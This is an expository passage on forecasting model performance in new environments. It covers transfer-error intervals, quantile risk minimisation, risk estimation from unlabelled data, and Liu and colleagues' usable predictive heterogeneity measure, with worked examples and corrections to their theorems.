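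Two of the models are economic theories. The version of expected utility theory used here has one parameter, for risk aversion. Cumulative prospect theory has four parameters and allows for people distorting probabilities and valuing losses differently from gains. The other two models are a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the case being predicted.

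Andrews and colleagues use three measures of how well a model trained on one or more pools does in a new one. One is transfer deterioration, the ratio introduced earlier, which compares the transferred model with the same model refitted to the new pool. The other two are:

Transfer error = error of the transferred model in the new pool

Normalised transfer error = transfer error / lowest error of any of the compared models when fitted to the new pool

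Dividing a model's error by the lowest error corrects for pools that are harder to predict. The normalised and unnormalised errors rank models identically within a single pool, because the denominator is the same for every model. Their rankings can differ over many pools, but only because the normalised error gives more weight to failures in pools where good prediction was possible. Transfer deterioration measures the benefit of collecting new data and refitting.

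To make a forecast, the analyst trains a model on one pool, tests it on another and repeats this for every ordered pair. With 44 pools there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 pairs. The analyst then takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 1,892 errors as the ends of the forecast interval.

These percentiles describe pairs of observed pools, whereas the forecast concerns a pair that includes an unseen one. Imagine all 45 pools together and draw two at random, one for training and one for testing. The draw avoids the unseen pool with probability 44/45 × 43/44 = 43/45. When it does, the error lies between the two percentiles at least 90% of the time. When it does not, the error could be anything. The interval therefore covers the next error with probability at least 0.90 × 43/45 = 86%. For n pools, r of them used for training, and percentiles at levels 1 − q and q, the general guarantee is:

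P(next error lies in the interval) ≥ (2q − 1)(n − r)/(n + 1)

The guarantee depends on the number of pools, not the much larger number of pairs. For a one-sided forecast, q replaces 2q − 1. If the model is fixed in advance, r is 0, and setting q to 1 gives n/(n + 1), as in the simple rank argument. With five hospitals, the chance of a result worse than any seen so far is 1/6 for a fixed model and 2/6 for a model trained on one hospital and tested on another.

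In the May 2023 version of the paper, the interval for normalised transfer error ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, with guaranteed coverage of 81%. The March 2025 version gives the same endpoints from the same data but raises the guaranteed coverage to 86%, because the earlier proof subtracted the probability of the unseen pool twice, once for each end of the interval. The later version also renames the measure "transfer shortfall".

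| 86% interval | Transfer error (dollars) | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56–16.41 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 2.46–15.99 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75–33.62 | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 |
| Random forest | 2.71–31.39 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |

Tests within a single pool favored the machine learning methods instead. Both had lower errors than both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, but the differences were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times. In new pools, the lower ends of the intervals are nearly the same for all four models, but the upper ends differ widely. The machine learning methods often transfer well but sometimes do very badly, mainly when the training lotteries differ from the new ones.

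The ratios probably overstate how far the random forest falls short. Its two ratio columns are identical, which suggests that the forest had the lowest error when fitted to the new pool. Andrews and colleagues let its trees grow until they fitted the training data as closely as possible, and measured the denominator on those same data. A forest can partly memorise its training data, which makes the denominator lower than the error any model could achieve on new subjects. However, the first column has no such denominator, and its upper ends for the machine learning methods are still about twice those for the theories.

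Widening the 86% interval to include the smallest and largest of the 1,892 errors raises its coverage to 96%, the highest possible with 44 pools when one is used for training. The upper end of the interval for normalised transfer error then rises to 6.0 for cumulative prospect theory and 33 for the random forest. For transfer error in dollars, the upper end for prospect theory rises from 16 to about 28,000, presumably because a few pools involved far larger prizes than the rest.

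Adding more pools would make the estimates of the percentiles more precise, but the interval would not shrink towards a point, because the next pool would still differ from the others. Adding more subjects to each pool would change what the interval describes, from poorly estimated models to well-estimated ones.

### When the next environment comes from elsewhere

Exchangeability depends on what counts as an environment. Thirty of the 44 pools come from a single study in 30 countries. Treating pools as exchangeable means that the next pool may well come from that study too. For a forecast about a new paper, each paper should count as one environment. That leaves 14 environments, and the guarantee falls to 0.90 × 13/15 = 78%. The machine learning methods again transferred worse. The same choice arises with Epic's sepsis model. Most of its published results come from one hospital network, so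 they support a forecast for another hospital in that network better than for a hospital outside it.

Selection can also break the assumption. Experimenters choose where to work, and Andrews and colleagues cite a series of energy-saving experiments in which site characteristics were related to the size of the effect. They therefore let the new environment come from a different distribution than the observed ones. The likelihood ratio ω is the probability that the next environment is of a given kind, divided by the probability of that kind in the sample. If half of all future hospitals are rural but only a quarter of the tested ones were, ω is 2 for rural hospitals and 2/3 for the others. An analyst who knows ω can weight each test result by it before computing the percentiles.

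ω is usually unknown, but it may be reasonable to assume it lies between 1/Γ and Γ for some number Γ. The analyst then takes the most pessimistic percentiles that any permitted weighting could produce, and the factor (n − r)/(n + 1) in the guarantee becomes (n − r)/(n + Γ²). For a fixed model tested at five hospitals, the chance that it performs worse at the next hospital than at any of the five is then at most Γ²/(5 + Γ²). This bound rises from 1/6 when Γ = 1 to 4/9 when Γ = 2, so even a moderate difference between the tested hospitals and future ones means that five results guarantee very little. With 44 pools and one training pool, raising Γ from 1 to 2 lowers the guarantee only from 86% to 81%, although the interval also becomes wider.

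An analyst who cannot bound ω at all may still be able to compare two models. For every Γ, the most pessimistic upper end was no higher for cumulative prospect theory than for the random forest, on all three measures and at every percentile from the median up. This comparison uses each model's own worst weighting. A stricter one applies the same weighting to both models and requires prospect theory to do at least as well under every possible weighting. Prospect theory passed this test only from about the 95th percentile up for transfer error, the 87th for the normalised measure and the 65th for deterioration. Its advantage therefore depends on the sampling assumption in ordinary cases, but not much in bad ones.

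### Minimising a quantile of the risk

All of these forecasts take the model, or the method of training it, as given. Eastwood and colleagues propose quantile risk minimisation, which uses the same kind of assumption to choose the model. It selects the model with the lowest α-quantile of risk over environments. The model's risk in a new environment is at or below this quantile with probability at least α. With α = 0.5, the method minimises the median risk, which is the same as minimising the average risk if the median and average are equal for every model. With α = 1, it minimises the worst-case risk among environments that have some chance of occurring.

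In practice the trainer has only a handful of risks, one for each training environment. The raw α-quantile of those risks can never exceed the largest of them, even though a future environment could be worse. Eastwood and colleagues therefore smooth the distribution by replacing each observed risk with a bell curve centred on it and averaging the curves. The smoothed distribution's tail extends beyond the largest observed risk, and the width of the bell curves, called the bandwidth, determines how far.

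They mention two standard rules for setting the bandwidth. The Gaussian-optimal rule makes it proportional to the standard deviation of the risks. Silverman's rule of thumb uses the distance between the quartiles when that gives a smaller value, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. Applied to the five-hospital example, the rules give these 0.75-quantiles, in percent:

| | Model A | Model B |
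|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Silverman's rule of thumb | 11.8 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian-optimal rule | 15.8 | 13.5 |

Setting the bandwidth by Silverman's rule leads to model A, while the Gaussian-optimal rule leads to model B. The results differ because hospital 5 raises model A's standard deviation but leaves its quartiles unchanged. With so few environments, the choice of model depends on the bandwidth rule as well as the data. Eastwood and colleagues say that each way of setting the bandwidth encodes a different assumption about how heavy the tail is.

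As α approaches 1, the estimated quantile depends increasingly on the tail. If the bandwidth grows with the spread of the risks, a high enough α favours a model with equal risks in every training environment over one with uneven risks, even if the first model's average risk is higher.

The method computes its quantile from the same environments it trains on, so the rank argument does not apply. Eastwood and colleagues instead justify the method with a theorem that holds simultaneously for every model in the predictive family, including the one that training selects. The theorem leaves an error in the estimated risk, which vanishes as the number of observations per environment grows, and an error in the probability α, which vanishes only as the number of environments grows. Training on five hospitals at α = 0.9 may therefore target a quantile quite different from the 0.9-quantile. In their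 experiments, the algorithm still outperformed leading alternatives on several standard multi-environment datasets.

### Unlabelled data from the new environment

So far we have treated the new environment as a random draw about which nothing is known. But a hospital can often supply its patients' records before anyone has recorded the outcomes the model predicts. The task is then to estimate the risk in that particular environment rather than to forecast it in some future one.

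Forecasting a model's performance is straightforward under pure covariate shift. Suppose a model has an error rate of 8% for patients under 65 and 20% for older patients, and that 30% of patients at the original hospital are older. The overall error rate there is 11.6%. If the new hospital's records show that 70% of its patients are older, the expected rate is 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 20% = 16.4%. This forecast needs no outcomes from the new hospital, but it assumes that the error rate within each age group stays the same.

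Under conditional shift, the relationship between inputs and outcome differs between environments. Two hospitals can have identical records but opposite relationships between the records and the outcome, so no method can estimate the error from inputs alone without assuming something about how the environments differ. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) showed that test error can be estimated from unlabelled data if certain conditional independencies hold in both environments, even when the best predictor differs between them. Variables are conditionally independent if they carry no information about one another once certain other variables are known.

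Most practical methods rely on the model's own outputs. One, called average thresholded confidence, starts from labelled data like the training data. If the model is right in 90% of those cases, the analyst finds the confidence level that the model exceeds in 90% of them. If the model exceeds that level in only 75% of cases in the new environment, its predicted accuracy is 75%. Another method uses how often separately trained models agree. Both methods fail when models make more mistakes but remain confident or continue to agree.

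Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods for forecasting a model's performance in a new environment, using 29 data sets and 1,444 trained models. Four of the data sets consist of artificially corrupted images, for example with added noise. The others involve natural shifts, such as a different camera location, time period, image style or demographic group. Most of the methods worked well on the artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often, but generally failed on the natural shifts. Success on corrupted images is therefore little reason to trust one of these methods in a new environment such as a different hospital.

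The main comparison in the benchmark uses rank correlation, which measures whether a method puts performances in the right order. Many of the methods produce a score, not an estimated accuracy. Such a score may help someone choose between models, but even a perfect ranking would not show whether the best model's error rate is 5% or 25%.

The labelled data from the original environment can also be misleading. A hospital may record outcomes only for patients it follows up, and a bank observes repayment only for loans it approves. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) addresses how to evaluate predictions under both this kind of selection bias and distribution shift. In the age example, suppose the original hospital followed up only half of its older patients, and the model's error rate was 20% for that half and 30% for the other. The true error rate for older patients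 is then 25%, and the expected rate at the new hospital is 19.9% instead of 16.4%. Reweighting by age cannot correct this, because the older patients with labels do not represent all older patients.

Using a small number of labels from the new hospital avoids most of these assumptions. If staff record the outcomes of 100 randomly chosen patients and the model is wrong for 12 of them, the 95% interval for its error rate is roughly 6% to 18%. The prediction interval calculated on the logit scale from five other hospitals was 2.7% to 37%.

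## Usable predictive heterogeneity: what separate models would gain

With enough labels from a new hospital, staff can fit a new model there as well as estimate the existing model's error rate. Whether a new model is worthwhile depends on the second kind of predictive heterogeneity, the improvement that separate models would bring. Liu and colleagues call this usable predictive heterogeneity and measure it in units of information.

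Rose and Lizotte (2016) used the phrase "predictive heterogeneity" in *gLOP*, before Liu and colleagues defined their measure. They applied it to data in which most cases are easy to predict but a model trained on everything does badly on a few "predictive outliers". One of their tasks is to predict a clinician's rating of depression from the patient's own rating, with hundreds of patients but at most 15 observations for each. Their method gives each patient coefficients made of a shared part and a personal correction, and penalises both so that many corrections stay at zero. They suggest recording more features about the existing patients if some turn out to be outliers, and collecting more training examples if none do. Rose and Lizotte know from the start which observations belong to which patient, whereas Liu and colleagues' definition also covers groups that nobody has recorded. Liu and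 colleagues also reduce heterogeneity to one number, which *gLOP* does not do.

### Information that a model can use

The measure starts from entropy, which is the uncertainty of an outcome. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and an outcome that is yes or no with equal chance has an entropy of log 2 = 0.69 nats. Mutual information is the amount by which the inputs reduce this uncertainty:

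I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the outcome and H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains once the inputs are known.

Mutual information does not depend on how hard the inputs are to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to a reader who cannot break the code. A simpler example has two independent yes-or-no inputs, each equally likely to be yes, and an outcome that is yes when exactly one input is yes. The inputs determine the outcome, so the mutual information is 0.69 nats, but a logistic regression on the two inputs can do no better than predict a 50% chance of yes every time.

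Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a predictive family V. Write f[x](y) for the probability that model f assigns to outcome y after seeing input x, or the probability density if the outcome is continuous. Then:

H_V(Y|X) = lowest E[−log f[X](Y)] over all f in V

H_V(Y) = the same quantity when the models receive no input

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The last quantity is called V-information. The penalty −log f[x](y), known as log loss, is large when the model gave a low probability to the observed outcome. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest risk the family V can reach under this loss. If V contains every possible model, V-information equals mutual information.

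The family V must meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. For any prediction that some model in V can make, V must also contain a model that makes that prediction for every input. Straight lines with an intercept meet this condition because the slope can be zero. The condition ensures that V-information is never negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the corresponding value for a single case can still be negative, if the model would have predicted that case better without the input.

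V-information also differs from mutual information in that computation can increase it and it depends on the direction of prediction. In the example with two yes-or-no inputs, adding their product as a third input raises the V-information of logistic regression from 0 to 0.69 nats, although the two inputs already determine the product. Direction matters because a model family that easily predicts Y from X may be unable to predict X from Y.

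For regression, a convenient family predicts a normal distribution with mean a + bx and variance 1. Its log loss is ½(y − a − bx)² plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the subtraction:

I_V(X→Y) = ½ [Var(Y) − lowest mean squared error]

Xu and colleagues prove that if the variance is fixed at ½ instead, V-information equals the variance that linear regression explains, which is R² times Var(Y).

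### Information within sub-populations

Let G be a variable that assigns each observation to one of finitely many sub-populations. Liu and colleagues call it an environment variable, and it may be a recorded attribute such as the hospital, an unrecorded one, or partly random. They compute the V-information in each sub-population, with the best model for that sub-population, and average the results in proportion to size. The gain from the split is this average minus the V-information of the undivided data:

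Gain(G) = I_V(X→Y|G) − I_V(X→Y)

The two constructed cases from the opening section show how this works when the models are straight lines with their variance fixed at 1. In case A, the slope is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other. Var(Y) is 1.25 in each environment and in the pooled data, and the pooled line's error is also 1.25, so the pooled information is 0. Separate lines reduce the error to 0.25, which gives ½(1.25 − 0.25) = 0.5 nats in each environment. In case B, where only the noise differs between environments, the inputs explain a variance of 1 whether the data are pooled or separate, so the information is 0.5 nats either way.

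These results depend on fixing the variance. If the variance of each model's prediction is also fitted, its best value is the model's mean squared error, and the information becomes ½ log[Var(Y) / mean squared error]. In case B this is ½ log(2/1) = 0.35 nats for the pooled data, ½ log(1.1/0.1) = 1.20 nats in the first environment and ½ log(2.9/1.9) = 0.21 nats in the second.

| Nats | Case A | Case B |
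|---|---|---|
| Variance fixed at 1: pooled information | 0 | 0.5 |
| Variance fixed at 1: average with separate models | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain | 0.5 | 0 |
| Learnable variance: pooled information | 0 | 0.35 |
| Learnable variance: average with separate models | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Gain | 0.80 | 0.36 |

Case B now shows a gain of 0.36 nats, although the separate models fit the same line as the pooled one and differ only in their variance. The pooled model uses one variance everywhere, so its predicted ranges are too wide in the first environment and too narrow in the second. This matters to a doctor who needs a range of likely values, but not to one who uses only the point prediction. Because the measure depends on the model family, a reported value is hard to interpret unless the family is also stated.

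Enlarging the family can also reduce the gain. In the opening section's example, the outcome is |X| plus noise and each environment contains only one sign of X. Separate straight lines gain ½(0.61 − 0.25) = 0.18 nats over the pooled line, but the gain is 0 once the family includes V-shaped functions.

Fitting separate models also differs from giving one model the environment as an extra input. In a linear model, an indicator for the hospital lets the intercept differ between hospitals, but not the slope. In case A the indicator would not help, since both intercepts are 0.

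### The supremum over splits

So far the split has been known. Usable predictive heterogeneity is the supremum of the gain, meaning its least upper limit, over a set of allowed splits:

Usable predictive heterogeneity = sup over allowed G of [I_V(X→Y|G) − I_V(X→Y)]

The set must include at least one split that is unrelated to the inputs and the outcome, such as a coin flip for each patient. Liu and colleagues prove four basic properties:

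- Allowing more splits can never lower the value.
- The value is never negative. A coin flip produces groups that all look like the whole population, so its gain is 0, and the supremum is at least that.
- For a discrete outcome, the value is at most H_V(Y|X), the log loss of the best pooled model.
- If V contains every possible model, the value equals the largest possible increase in ordinary mutual information.

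The upper limit holds because splitting can at best eliminate the pooled model's loss. This assumes that log loss is never negative, which is true for discrete outcomes because a probability cannot exceed 1. For continuous outcomes the model predicts a density, which can exceed 1, so the loss can be negative and the argument fails. *Measuring the Predictive Heterogeneity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the earlier conference version, stated the limit for all outcomes. The longer version restricts it to discrete outcomes, but one of its later theorems still depends on the unrestricted form, as shown below.

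### How the gain relates to regret

The gain is closely related to regret, because regret measures how far a model's risk is above the lowest risk the family could reach, and H_V is such a lowest risk. The derivation below is not one of Liu and colleagues' theorems. It follows from the definitions and uses log loss throughout.

The pooled model's average risk is H_V(Y|X). With the best model in each sub-population, the average risk is H_V(Y|X, G). The difference is the pooled model's average regret:

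Average regret = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X, G)

Writing out the gain in full gives

Gain(G) = [H_V(Y|G) − H_V(Y|X, G)] − [H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)]

and rearranging the four terms gives

Average regret = Gain(G) + [H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|G)]

The term in brackets is the improvement from the split when the models receive no inputs. It cannot be negative, because a separate constant prediction for each group does at least as well on average as one constant prediction for all groups. It is positive when the outcome's distribution differs between groups in a way the family can represent. The pooled model's average regret is therefore at least as large as the gain.

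In case A with the variance fixed at 1, both environments have the same mean outcome, so the extra term is 0 and the average regret is 0.5 nats. This matches the regret of 1 in squared error, because the log loss contains half the squared error. In case B with a learnable variance, the average regret is 0.42 nats, the sum of a gain of 0.36 and an extra term of 0.06.

The pooled model has the lowest average risk in the family, so no other single model in the family can have a lower average regret. The largest of several numbers is at least their average, so every model in the family has a regret of at least Gain(G) in some sub-population. In case A, no straight line has a regret below 0.5 nats in both environments, however it is trained. If the supremum over splits is 0.5, then for any model in the family and any number below 0.5, some allowed split contains a sub-population where the model's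 regret exceeds that number.

The extra term can also make the measure miss a real benefit from separate models. Suppose Y = X + noise at one hospital and Y = X + 2 + noise at another, with equally many patients, the same distribution of X and the same noise. The pooled line has an intercept of 1 and is off by 1 everywhere, so separate lines would reduce the mean squared error by 1. But the gain in information is 0, because the inputs explain the same variance, Var(X), with or without pooling. The extra term accounts for the entire regret of 0.5 nats. A hospital deciding whether to fit its own model should therefore look at regret, because Liu and colleagues measure how much more the inputs help predict the outcome after a split, and a different base rate does not change that.

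The gain from a particular split can be negative. Suppose Y = X + noise at both hospitals, and X has variance 1 at each but mean 1 at one and −1 at the other. The pooled variance of X is 2, so the pooled information is 1 nat, but within each hospital it is only 0.5. The gain is −0.5 nats and the extra term is 0.5, which add up to a regret of 0, so separate models do no harm. The gain is negative because part of the information X provided in the pooled data was about which hospital the patient came from.

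### An input whose meaning changes

Liu and colleagues calculate the approximate value of the measure for two kinds of data in which an input is misleading. The first they call endogeneity with selection bias. The outcome depends on a stable input S, partly through a straight line and partly through a curve f(S) that no straight line in S can capture. A second input Z is related to the curve, but the strength and direction of the relationship, r, depend on the sub-population:

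Y = βS + f(S) + outcome noise

Z = r f(S) + input noise

The family consists of linear models in S and Z with the prediction variance fixed at 1. These models cannot compute f(S), so they use Z as a substitute. If r is positive in one sub-population and negative in another, a coefficient on Z that improves predictions in one makes them worse in the other, and the pooled model has to use a single coefficient for both.

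Write F for the average of f(S)² and σ² for the average variance of the input noise. The theorem gives this approximation when all splits are allowed:

[Var(r) F + σ²] / [E(r²) F + σ²] × F

The result depends on how much r varies between sub-populations relative to its overall size, and on F, the strength of the curve that the linear family cannot represent. If F were 0, there would be no curve for Z to stand in for.

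Let r be 1.9 for four fifths of the data and −1.9 for the rest, with F = 1 and σ² = 0.1. Then E(r²) = 3.61, the mean of r is 1.14, and Var(r) = 3.61 − 1.30 = 2.31. The formula gives 2.41/3.71 = 0.65. If the two groups are equally large, the mean of r is 0, Var(r) rises to 3.61, and the formula gives 1.0.

These figures are twice as large as they should be. In the proof, the formula comes from an expression for 2σ²H_V(Y|X), where σ² here is the prediction variance. Setting this variance to 1 leaves 2H_V(Y|X), so the information is half the formula, but the theorem omits the half. The theorem's bound on the approximation error does include it. With an outcome noise variance of 0.1, that bound is at most 0.05, which would put the 4:1 value between 0.60 and 0.70. That range is impossible, because with the prediction variance fixed at 1, no split can gain more than half the pooled model's mean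 squared error, and that half is ½(0.65 + 0.1) = 0.375. The corrected approximations are 0.32 nats for the 4:1 mixture and 0.50 for the 1:1 mixture.

Separate models for the two true groups come close to these values. Each can use Z fully, so its error beyond the outcome noise is only 0.1/3.71 = 0.027. The gain from this split is ½(0.650 − 0.027) = 0.31 nats in the 4:1 mixture and 0.49 in the 1:1 mixture.

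Moving from the 4:1 mixture to the 1:1 mixture increases the gain from separate models by more than half, but reduces the pooled model's performance spread from 2.3 to zero. In the 4:1 mixture, the pooled model gives Z a coefficient of 0.31, which suits the majority. Its mean squared error, excluding outcome noise, is 0.18 in the large group and 2.52 in the small one. In the 1:1 mixture, it ignores Z, and its error is 1.0 in both groups.

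A second theorem covers what Liu and colleagues call endogeneity with hidden variables. Here the outcome causes Z, as a disease causes a symptom, so Z also reflects the outcome noise: Z = r × (f(S) + outcome noise) + input noise. The approximation has the same form, with F replaced by F plus the outcome noise variance, and needs the same correction. Such misleading inputs can produce heterogeneity even when F is 0, because Z helps predict the outcome noise, which S cannot predict.

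### Does the measure ignore noise?

Liu and colleagues say that their measure is insensitive to independent noise. They support this with a theorem about homogeneous data, where one relationship holds for everyone. The linear part of the theorem assumes Y = βX + noise, a linear family with a fixed variance, and two sub-populations. They consider only splits that leave the noise independent of X within each sub-population, and conclude that the measure is exactly 0.

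The reason is easy to see if the models have an intercept. Under this restriction, the best slope in every sub-population is still β, so the information in each sub-population is proportional to β² times its variance of X. The average variance within groups cannot exceed the overall variance, so no split can increase the average information.

The restriction is essential. Suppose X and the noise are both standard normal, β = 1, and we split patients into two groups by whether X and the noise have the same sign. In the same-sign group, the noise pushes the outcome further in the direction of X, so the slope rises to 1.64. In the other group, it falls to 0.36. The gain is about 0.20 nats, and the data look like a milder version of case A, even though a single line generated all of them.

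The gain grows with more groups. Suppose an analyst sorts patients into bands by the ratio of the pooled model's error to X. Within a narrow band, the outcome is almost exactly a multiple of X, so a separate line there has almost no error. If X and the noise are normal, every band also has a mean outcome of 0. As the bands get narrower, the gain therefore approaches its limit, half the pooled model's mean squared error. When all splits are allowed, the measure depends only on this pooled error, which includes noise. Its value is 0.625 nats in case A and 0.5 in case B, compared with 0.5 and 0 for the actual environments.

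#### Randomly flipped labels

The problem is clearest in classification. Suppose an input determines a yes-or-no label, the two labels are equally common, and 20% of the labels are then flipped at random. The best pooled model predicts the original label with 80% confidence, and its log loss is −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.50 nats. Its information is therefore 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats.

If the split instead separates patients with flipped labels from those with unflipped labels, the input predicts the label perfectly within each group, with the relationship reversed in the flipped group. Separate models have a log loss of 0 in both groups, so the information rises to 0.69 nats and the gain is 0.50 nats. Pure label noise therefore produces a gain equal to H_V(Y|X), the highest value the measure can take for these data.

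Refining the formula cannot correct this, because the data are ambiguous. If 20% of patients belonged to an unrecorded group in which the input had the opposite meaning, the inputs and labels would have the same joint distribution. Any measure calculated from that distribution alone must give both situations the same value.

The theorem's restriction does not extend directly to labels. If "noise" means the flip itself, it is constant within each group and therefore independent of the input, so the restriction allows the harmful split. A restriction that works is that G carries no information about the outcome once the inputs are known. The outcome then depends on the inputs in the same way in every group. If the family contains this relationship, the pooled model is the best one in every group, so its average regret is 0. Since the gain cannot exceed the average regret, no allowed split has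 a positive gain, and the measure is 0.

But this restriction would exclude the real split in case A along with the spurious ones. There, an analyst who knows the environment as well as X can tell whether to expect X or −X. A more useful rule would allow only splits based on the inputs and on recorded attributes unrelated to the noise, such as the hospital. Random flips are equally common at every hospital, so they produce no gain, while case A keeps its 0.5 nats. However, the measure could then no longer reveal groups that nobody recorded, and revealing them is much of its appeal.

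#### Continuous outcomes

The other part of the theorem covers more general homogeneous data, where the outcome is any function of the inputs plus normal noise with variance σ². Neither the function nor the prediction variance is fixed in the models. According to the theorem, the measure cannot exceed πσ², however the data are split.

Splitting patients by their noise can produce a gain above this limit. Suppose Y = X + noise, with Var(X) = 1 and σ² = 0.1, so the claimed maximum is 0.31 nats. The pooled information is ½ log(1.1/0.1) = 1.20 nats. If one group contains the patients with positive noise and the other those with negative noise, each group's line can include the group's average noise in its intercept, which leaves a noise variance of 0.036. The information in each group is then ½ log(1.036/0.036) = 1.68 nats, a gain of 0.48. Dividing the noise into four equally likely bins gives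 a gain of 1.14 nats, and the gain grows without bound as the bins become finer.

The proof fails because it assumes that the measure cannot exceed the pooled model's log loss, an assumption that holds only for discrete outcomes. Its other step, showing that this loss is at most πσ², is correct. With σ² = 0.01, the best pooled log loss is ½ log(2πe × 0.01) = −0.88 nats, so the assumption would force a nonnegative measure to be at most −0.88.

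Fixing the prediction variance helps, because X then explains the same variance in every bin and sorting patients by noise alone gains nothing. Requiring the noise to be independent of the inputs within each group would not help, since both splits above already satisfy that condition. The linear part of the theorem holds because it combines a fixed variance with a restriction on the splits, and neither is sufficient alone.

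### How much data an estimate needs

In practice an analyst has a sample, not the full distribution. For K sub-populations and N observations, Liu and colleagues prove that the value calculated from the sample differs from the true one by at most

4(K + 1)𝓡 + 2(K + 1)B √[2 log(1/δ) / N]

with probability at least 1 − 2(K + 1)δ. B limits the size of the log-probabilities that the models can produce. 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models and splits together could fit random plus and minus signs attached to the observations.

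The guarantee is loose at ordinary sample sizes. With a yes-or-no outcome, two sub-populations, 10,000 observations and no predicted probability below 1% (which makes B = 4.6), the second term alone is 0.86 nats at 95% confidence. That is more than the outcome's maximum possible entropy, 0.69 nats. Reducing the term to 0.05 nats would take about 2.9 million observations. Actual errors may be much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case.

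The first term is the more serious difficulty. Liu and colleagues say that it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, which is typical of simple classes of models. But the theorem's definition of 𝓡 also includes the splits, which can assign each combination of inputs and outcome to any group. If every patient's record is unique, a split can fit any pattern of random signs by putting the observations with a plus sign in one group and those with a minus sign in the other, so 𝓡 stays roughly constant as the sample grows. The guarantee is useful only if the analyst also limits the splits, for instance to those based on a simple rule or a few recorded attributes.

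## Finding sub-populations that no one has labelled

Limiting the splits to recorded attributes makes the gain easier to estimate, but it cannot reveal groups that nobody recorded. Trying every possible split is infeasible, because there are about 10^3010 ways to split 10,000 patients into two groups. Liu and colleagues instead search by gradient descent, using their information maximization (IM) algorithm. It takes the inputs, the outcomes and a chosen number of groups K, and returns each observation's probability of belonging to each group.

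### The information maximization algorithm

These probabilities form a weight matrix W, where w_ij is the probability that observation i belongs to group j. Each row sums to 1.

The algorithm works on two levels. On the inner level it fits one model f_j to each group, counting each observation in proportion to its weight there. A patient with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 affects the first model's fit four times as much as the second's. On the outer level it changes the weights to reduce this objective:

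(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j w_ij loss(f_j(x_i), y_i) + U(W)

The first part is the average loss of the separate models. The second part, U(W), is a label term that depends only on the weights and the outcomes. For regression, U(W) is the variance of the groups' mean outcomes, and for classification it is minus the average entropy of the labels within the groups.

Without the label term, the algorithm could reduce the loss by sorting patients by outcome. In case A from the opening section, Y is X plus noise in one environment and −X plus noise in the other. If X and the noise are normal, the pooled line has a mean squared error of 1.25. Splitting the patients into positive and negative outcomes lowers the error to 0.45, although X is still useless in both groups. The label term adds the variance of the group means, 0.80, which brings the objective back to 1.25. Splitting by the true environments gives an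 error of 0.25 and equal group means, so the objective is 0.25.

To update the weights, the algorithm needs the derivative of the objective with respect to each w_ij. The derivative has three parts: the change in the label term, the loss of model j on observation i, and the effect of the new weight on the fitted models. For regression, the first two combine into a simple expression, apart from a term that is the same for every group:

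(y_i − f_j(x_i))² − (y_i − ȳ_j)²

Here ȳ_j is the mean outcome in group j. An observation's weight therefore moves towards the group where the model improves most over predicting the group's mean.

If each model were fitted completely, the third part would be zero, because the model would already minimise the same weighted loss. In practice, the algorithm fits each model with a limited number of gradient steps. Liu and colleagues account only for how the weights affect the last step, which avoids differentiating through the whole fitting process.

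After the update, a row may contain negative numbers or no longer sum to 1, so the algorithm replaces it with the nearest valid row. Suppose an observation in case A has x = 1, y = 1.2 and weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the current lines have slopes of 0.5 and −0.5. The squared errors are 0.49 and 2.89, and both group means are 0. A step of size 0.1 changes the weights to 0.451 and 0.211. Adding 0.169 to each gives 0.62 and 0.38, which sum to 1.

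The starting weights have to differ between groups. If every weight is 1/K, all the models are identical and no observation moves to another group. Liu and colleagues prove that minimising the objective is equivalent to finding the largest gain in the sample, but gradient descent may stop at a split that is better than similar splits but not the best overall.

Even a perfect search would not recover the true environments in case A. Assigning each observation to the nearer of the two lines puts about 15% of them in the wrong environment, mostly those with X near 0, where the lines almost meet. After refitting, the objective is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the true split.

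### Expectation maximization and k-means

Expectation maximization (EM), a standard way to fit mixtures of models, also alternates between computing group probabilities and refitting the group models. It computes the probability that an observation belongs to a group directly from the group's size and the probability of the observed outcome under that group's model. Each round raises the likelihood, the probability of the observed outcomes under the whole mixture.

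The likelihood that EM maximizes has no label term. In the previous section's example of two hospitals with the same slope but different average outcomes, EM will separate the hospitals if the noise is small, but separating them does not improve the IM objective. Liu and colleagues say the label term is also why EM cannot solve their problem efficiently.

K-means groups observations with similar inputs and ignores the outcomes. In case A, it would separate low values of X from high ones instead of finding the two environments, and the best line in each group would still be flat.

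### How many groups

Adding a group never lowers the largest possible gain, since the new group can duplicate an old one. Maximizing the gain therefore cannot identify the right number of groups, K. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for the point where the gain starts to rise more slowly, or comparing the models fitted to each group. If two models are nearly the same, K is probably too large. For neural networks, whose parameters are hard to compare, they suggest testing each group's model on the other groups.

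They tested the effect of K in a simulation with 11,000 observations in four sub-populations. The slope between a misleading input and the outcome was 3 in the largest group and −1, −2 and −3 in the others. In the test data, it was −3. Test error fell as K rose to 4 and changed little after that.

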